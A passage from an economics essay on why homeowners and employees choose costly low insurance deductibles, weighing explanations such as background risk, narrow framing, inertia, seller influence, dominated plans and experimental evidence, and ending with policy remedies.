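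### Background risk and narrow framing

All of these explanations assume that homeowners consider the deductible by itself. Economists usually assume instead that people add the possible outcomes of each gamble to everything else in their lives and judge the total (O'Donoghue and Sprenger 2018, *Reference-Dependent Preferences*).

Safra and Segal showed that Rabin's argument can still apply to theories that keep this assumption. Their extension requires certain conditions on how attitudes to risk change as prospects improve, and it does not cover the rank-dependent theory of probability weighting used in the flood study. Halving a small gamble cuts the amount someone would pay to avoid it to about a quarter under expected utility, but only to about half under rank-dependent weighting. Under the latter, people can therefore dislike small risks without being absurdly afraid of large ones. To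 apply Rabin's argument to this theory, Safra and Segal had to consider people who refuse small gambles while already facing other risks.

Homeowners normally face such background risk, since their incomes vary, their cars break down, and their savings rise and fall with the market. Kőszegi and Rabin calculate how much it matters for a fifty-fifty gamble to win or lose $100. A loss-averse person who must decide well in advance, and faces no other risk, would pay $71 to avoid the gamble. If the person's wealth might already rise or fall by up to $1,000 for other reasons, the price drops to $1.84. With swings of up to $10,000, it is 7 cents. Loss aversion has little effect in these cases because another $100 rarely makes the difference between a gain and a loss.

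The economists Xiaosheng Mu, Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz have proved a more general result. With realistic background risk, people cannot simultaneously be averse to small favorable gambles, take account of the background risk and avoid stochastically dominated options. An option is stochastically dominated if another gives at least as good a chance of ending up with any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts, so choosing it means accepting worse odds for nothing in return. The result holds for prospect theory and rank-dependent utility as well as expected utility.

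The $1,000 deductible is such a gamble. It saves the average customer $100 for certain, in exchange for a 4.3 percent chance of paying $500 more. Taken alone, it does not dominate the low deductible, because the customer could end up $400 behind. But if income and other expenses already vary widely enough, that possible loss adds little to the variation, and the average gain of about $80 can improve the odds of reaching every level of wealth. In that case, a customer who took those other risks into account and still bought the low deductible would be choosing worse odds of reaching each level.

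Loss aversion and probability weighting can explain these choices only if people judge each risk by itself, apart from their wealth and other risks. This is called narrow framing, and most people probably do it. Barseghyan and colleagues assume it in their model, treating each household's three deductibles as separate decisions, partly to keep the calculations manageable and partly because psychologists have found that people often decide this way.

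People can also frame a choice narrowly in time. Bushong describes a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who refused a coin flip to win $200 or lose $100 but was willing to take a hundred of them. Loss aversion can explain this if he judged the hundred flips as a single gamble, because the wins and losses would largely cancel out. A deductible is also a repeated gamble. At the average claim rate, a customer who kept the $1,000 deductible for 23 years would have only about one chance in 300 of making enough claims to lose money by it. But the renewal notice comes once a year with a price for that year only, so customers may judge each year separately.

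## Do people want low deductibles, or are they making a mistake?

All the calculations so far assume that homeowners chose their deductibles. That is doubtful for many of Sydnor's long-standing customers, who may simply have kept renewing an old policy.

### Old policies and new customers

Sydnor compared new and long-term customers who faced the same current price (Schilbach reproduces the figures). When lowering the deductible from $1,000 to $500 cost $50 a year, 90 percent of customers insured for less than three years had a deductible below $1,000, as did 95 percent of those insured for more than ten. When it cost $100, only 67 percent of the new customers had one that low, while the share among long-term customers hardly changed. Unlike new customers, long-term customers seem mostly to ignore the current price.

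Inertia may explain most of the $250 deductibles, which customers could have chosen years earlier and never changed, but it can't explain why new customers chose $500. Customers with a $250 deductible had been with the company for 13.5 years on average, compared with 5.8 years for those with $500. Only 6 percent of the customers who joined during the sample year took the $250 deductible, although 35 percent of all customers held it. Among those new customers, 55 percent took the $500 deductible and only 39 percent took $1,000.

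Inertia can't explain why people chose a low deductible in the first place, even if they have simply kept it since. Households with a $250 deductible were also about nine years older on average than those with $500, and they may always have been more cautious, not just slower to change their policies.

### Agents and menus

Some customers may have chosen a low deductible because an agent recommended it. According to Schilbach, Sydnor thought this possible but pointed out that the company's agents often suggested high deductibles to bring the price down, because the company was not a low-cost provider. That makes sense, since an agent on commission earns little from another $100 of premium and risks losing the customer to a cheaper rival.

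Still, nobody recorded these conversations, and sellers can strongly influence what people buy. In *The Influence of Sellers on Contract Choice*, Collier and Ragin (2018) studied 180,000 households in the federal flood program, where every insurer sells the same product at the same rates. About 12 percent of new policyholders bought coverage limits above the cost of replacing their homes. The share ranged from zero at some insurers to a third at others, and differences between insurers remained after they controlled for buyers' characteristics. If an insurer can get a third of its new customers to buy excess coverage, it could presumably also persuade them to choose a $500 deductible.

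The menu might also push people towards the middle, since many people avoid the extremes of a range, which here were $100 and $1,000. Sydnor replied that this doesn't explain why people chose $250 over $500, since both are in the middle. This reply is weaker for new customers, because few of them chose $250.

Flood insurance gives a better reason for doubt. Kunreuther and Pauly (2020), in *Do People Have a Bias for Low-Deductible Insurance?*, cite a study of a million Florida flood policies in which almost 80 percent of households took the lowest of six deductibles. But some of these households may not have actively chosen their deductible. Among 252,280 flood policies in high-risk areas active between 2013 and 2019, most homeowners kept the default deductible.

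### The same household's other deductibles

If households buy low deductibles on their home insurance because they dislike risk, they should dislike it about as much when they insure their cars. Levon Barseghyan, Jeffrey Prince and Joshua Teitelbaum tested this prediction in *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?* (2011) and rejected it. Many households chose deductibles as if they were more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars.

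Their test assumed that households maximize expected utility and know their own claim rates. A household that overweights small probabilities could fail the test even if its preferences were consistent, because it inflates a 2 percent risk proportionally much more than a 10 percent one. The result is therefore strong evidence against a single coefficient of risk aversion, but weaker evidence against stable preferences of some other kind.

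Households that choose a low deductible for one coverage tend to choose low ones for others. In the insurance data used in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2019), the correlation between the deductibles for collisions and for other damage to the car is 0.61. The correlation of either one with the home deductible is a little over a third. About 60 percent of households held the same deductible for both car coverages, although lowering it from $1,000 to $500 cost $42 on average for collisions and $23 for other damage. This seems to reflect habit as much as any weighing of two separate risks, and people may simply pick a familiar number and use it for both car coverages.

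Some of the purchases are hard to explain if buyers carefully compared the price with the benefit. Lowering the deductible for other damage from $100 to $50 cost an average of $46 a year, so a typical customer would have needed a claim almost every year to break even. About 4 percent of households had the $50 deductible, though they may have been offered lower prices than the average.

In Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle's model, buyers choose the best deductible among those they consider, but they may not consider the whole menu. In Sydnor's estimates, a customer with a $500 deductible appears extremely risk-averse because they turned down the $1,000 one. If they never considered the $1,000 deductible, we can't infer from their purchase whether they would pay $100 to avoid it.

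Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, apply the same idea to combinations of the two car deductibles. They also allow for two kinds of buyer, one who maximizes expected utility and one who distorts probabilities. The weakness of all such models is that economists don't observe which options buyers considered and have to infer it from how choices vary with prices and risks. This is difficult because a buyer who overlooked the $1,000 deductible can look much like one who saw it and disliked it.

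### Health plans that lose money whatever happens

The clearest evidence of a mistake comes from health insurance. In *Choose to Lose* (2017), Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Sydnor studied 23,894 employees of a large American firm. The firm's plans differed only in premiums and in how they split medical costs between employee and insurer. For nearly every plan with a lower deductible, an otherwise identical plan with a high deductible left employees better off whatever their medical costs.

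Most employees chose a dominated plan and paid extra equal to 24 percent of their chosen plans' premiums. Kunreuther and Pauly report that the average employee could have saved $373 a year by switching to the same coverage with a higher deductible. Employees with low incomes were more likely to choose a dominated plan, and most employees did not switch to a better one the following year.

No attitude to risk can justify paying more for a lower deductible than it can save. Suppose a plan costs $600 a year more and lowers the deductible by $500. An employee who buys it ends the year $600 worse off if they stay healthy and $100 worse off if they become seriously ill. Risk aversion can justify giving up money in good outcomes to have more in bad ones, but this buyer has less in both, so even expecting to be ill is no reason to choose the plan. The only serious excuse is timing, since an employee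 short of cash might prefer paying another $50 a month to finding $500 at once.

Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor ran further experiments with hypothetical choices to find out what had gone wrong. They found that people mostly did not understand what they were buying. Neither the size of the menu nor an informed dislike of high deductibles was the main reason.

Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimated that at roughly half of firms offering both a high- and a low-deductible plan, employees would be better off financially with the high-deductible plan however much medical care they used. The expected saving from choosing the high-deductible plan was typically more than $500 a year.

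If employees who expect large medical bills prefer the low-deductible plan, its average cost per member rises for reasons unrelated to the deductible. An employer who passes that difference on to employees can easily charge them more for the lower deductible than it could ever save them, without intending to trap anyone.

Home insurance is a less clear case, because a low-deductible policy does pay more after a loss. A customer who pays an extra $100 for a $500 deductible instead of a $1,000 one and then has a large claim ends the year $400 ahead. A strong enough dislike of large bills could justify the extra premium.

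Some homeowners were offered a nearly dominated option. For the owner of the $266,100 house in Sydnor's article, lowering the deductible from $250 to $100 cost $172 a year and could save at most $150 per claim, so it could pay off only in a year with two or more claims. Almost none of the company's customers held the $100 deductible. Homeowners seem at least to have noticed the worst bargain available.

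### Choices in the laboratory

Homeowners may misjudge their risk, so Kunreuther and Pauly told the 811 participants in an online experiment that each had a 20 percent chance of an illness costing 20,000 talers, an invented currency. Participants chose between health plans with deductibles of 500 and 2,500 talers. The lower deductible was worth 400 talers on average and cost either 320 or 500 talers more. One plan was the default, and everyone could switch.

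The table shows the share who chose the low deductible in the first round.

| Default plan | Low deductible costs 320 more | Low deductible costs 500 more |
|---|---|---|
| Low deductible | 55% | 50% |
| High deductible | 41% | 40% |

At 320 talers, the low deductible was cheap enough that anyone who was risk-neutral or risk-averse should have taken it. Many didn't, even when it was the default. Raising the price by more than half reduced demand by at most 5 percentage points, while changing the default shifted it by 10 to 14.

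In a second round, Kunreuther and Pauly offered everyone the same choice with the other plan as the default. Of the participants, 58 percent chose the same plan both times, 23 percent took the default both times, and 19 percent rejected the default both times. People who preferred low deductibles tended to describe themselves as more risk-averse or to value peace of mind more, but most of these links were statistically weak.

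Kunreuther and Pauly conclude that people have no strong general bias towards low deductibles. I don't think this refutes Sydnor, for several reasons related to the study's design.

The illness was almost five times as likely as a home insurance claim. Even the higher price was only a quarter above the expected value, while Sydnor's customers paid five times the expected value. The stakes were also tiny, since the deductibles differed by $2 and only about one participant in a hundred played for real money. Still, people with a stable preference for low deductibles should have responded more to the price and less to the default.

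In the experiment that found only weak links between people's risk attitudes and their insurance choices, Jaspersen and colleagues also tested seventeen models, including expected utility and prospect theory. All of them predicted choices poorly, often less accurately than random guesses. According to the study's summary in the AEA RCT Registry, people cared less about price than the models predicted, and they reacted to changes in the probability of a loss in the opposite direction from the predictions. If risk attitudes predict insurance choices this badly, it is risky to infer the attitudes from the choices, as Sydnor's calibration does.

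### Mistakes without any risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked participants to value lotteries, such as a 10 percent chance of $25, and riskless versions of them, such as 10 percent of $25 for certain. The riskless version in this example pays exactly $2.50, so attitudes to risk should not affect its value. Yet participants misvalued the certain amounts in much the same way as the lotteries, as if they were overweighting probabilities and averse to losses. The people who did this most in the riskless tasks also tended to do it most with lotteries.

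If insurance works the same way, a homeowner may pay $100 for the lower deductible because they are bad at working out what a small chance of saving $500 is worth, not because they especially dislike a $500 bill.

In a comment on Oprea's article, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions, and their answers produced the similarity between the two tasks. They also chose clearly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies.

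Oprea answered that the critics attacked claims the article did not make, and that it argued only that complexity influences how people value lotteries. Oprea added in *Reply to Data Colada* that the article does not reject prospect theory, which has always described behavior without settling what causes it. Oprea also objected that the critics' results for the median participant were fragile and unrepresentative. In *“Complexity” 2*, Simonsohn (2025) defended the use of medians.

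The criticism is a serious challenge to the claim that complexity explains prospect theory in general, but it gives less support to the idea that insurance buyers know what they want. If most participants misunderstood a short task that came with instructions and comprehension questions, then plenty of homeowners, whom no one tests before they buy, probably misunderstand their deductibles.

### What the buyers lose

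Whether the typical customer with a $500 deductible is worse off depends on which of their motives count as genuine preferences. If only money counts, the low deductible costs them about $80 a year more than it returns. If an unexpected bill really does hurt more than an ordinary expense, but overweighting its probability is an error, the deductible is worth about $48 a year by the laboratory estimates used earlier, and the customer still loses about $50. The value exceeds the price only if the overweighting also counts as a genuine preference, which raises the value to $114.

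Peace of mind is a real benefit that could make up the difference. Unlike the insurer's payment, it comes even in the many years without a claim. It would have to be worth about $80 a year, or $1.50 a week, which is not absurd. But the customer still has to find $500 after a loss, so the extra premium removes only half of what they would otherwise have to pay. Customers may also worry because they overestimate how often claims happen. If so, telling them that the average is one claim every 23 years might give them some of the same peace of mind for free.

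If homeowners have low deductibles because of inertia or oversight, there is little reason to respect the choice, and a customer who switched would be better off. Homeowners as a group would gain less, however. Insurers may use the profit on low deductibles to keep other premiums down, in which case careless customers are subsidizing careful ones. Among the employees in *Choose to Lose*, the careless were disproportionately poor.

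### Advice, defaults and rules

Better information is the easiest remedy to defend because it helps people who are mistaken and leaves everyone else free to buy what they like. An insurer could print a break-even figure beside each price, showing that the $500 deductible saves customers money only if they claim at least once every five years. If customers still bought it, that would be much better evidence of a real preference than anything in Sydnor's data.

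Kunreuther and Pauly suggest explaining that insurance is meant for large losses and how the savings from a high deductible add up over time. They suspect that some people treat insurance as an investment and want to get something back from it. They also warn that high deductibles in health insurance may lead people to skip worthwhile care, which is much less of a concern with home damage such as a broken window.

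Defaults would probably change more policies than information would. Kunreuther and Pauly note that New Jersey and Pennsylvania set opposite defaults when they introduced a choice between car insurance with a full or a limited right to sue. In New Jersey 80 percent of drivers kept the limited right, and in Pennsylvania 75 percent kept the full one. A default deductible of $1,000 for home insurance would save most customers money if they responded the same way. But some customers who wanted a lower deductible would also end up with the default, as would some who couldn't come up with $1,000 after a burst pipe, so the insurer would need to make switching easy.

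Bans are harder to justify. Taking the $500 deductible off the market would protect people who buy it by mistake, but it would hurt those who value it or need it. Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner learned in the 1970s that even a $100 minimum could be very unpopular. Requiring low deductibles would be no better, since many of Kunreuther and Pauly's participants preferred high ones.

The case for a ban is much stronger when an option is dominated, and regulators often have the power to act. The company in Barseghyan and Molinari's study needed the state insurance commissioner to approve its rating plan and could not depart from the approved plan. A commissioner could refuse to approve any lower deductible that adds more to the premium than it can save on a claim. That rule would have removed the $100 deductible for the owner of the $266,100 house and left the $500 one on sale.
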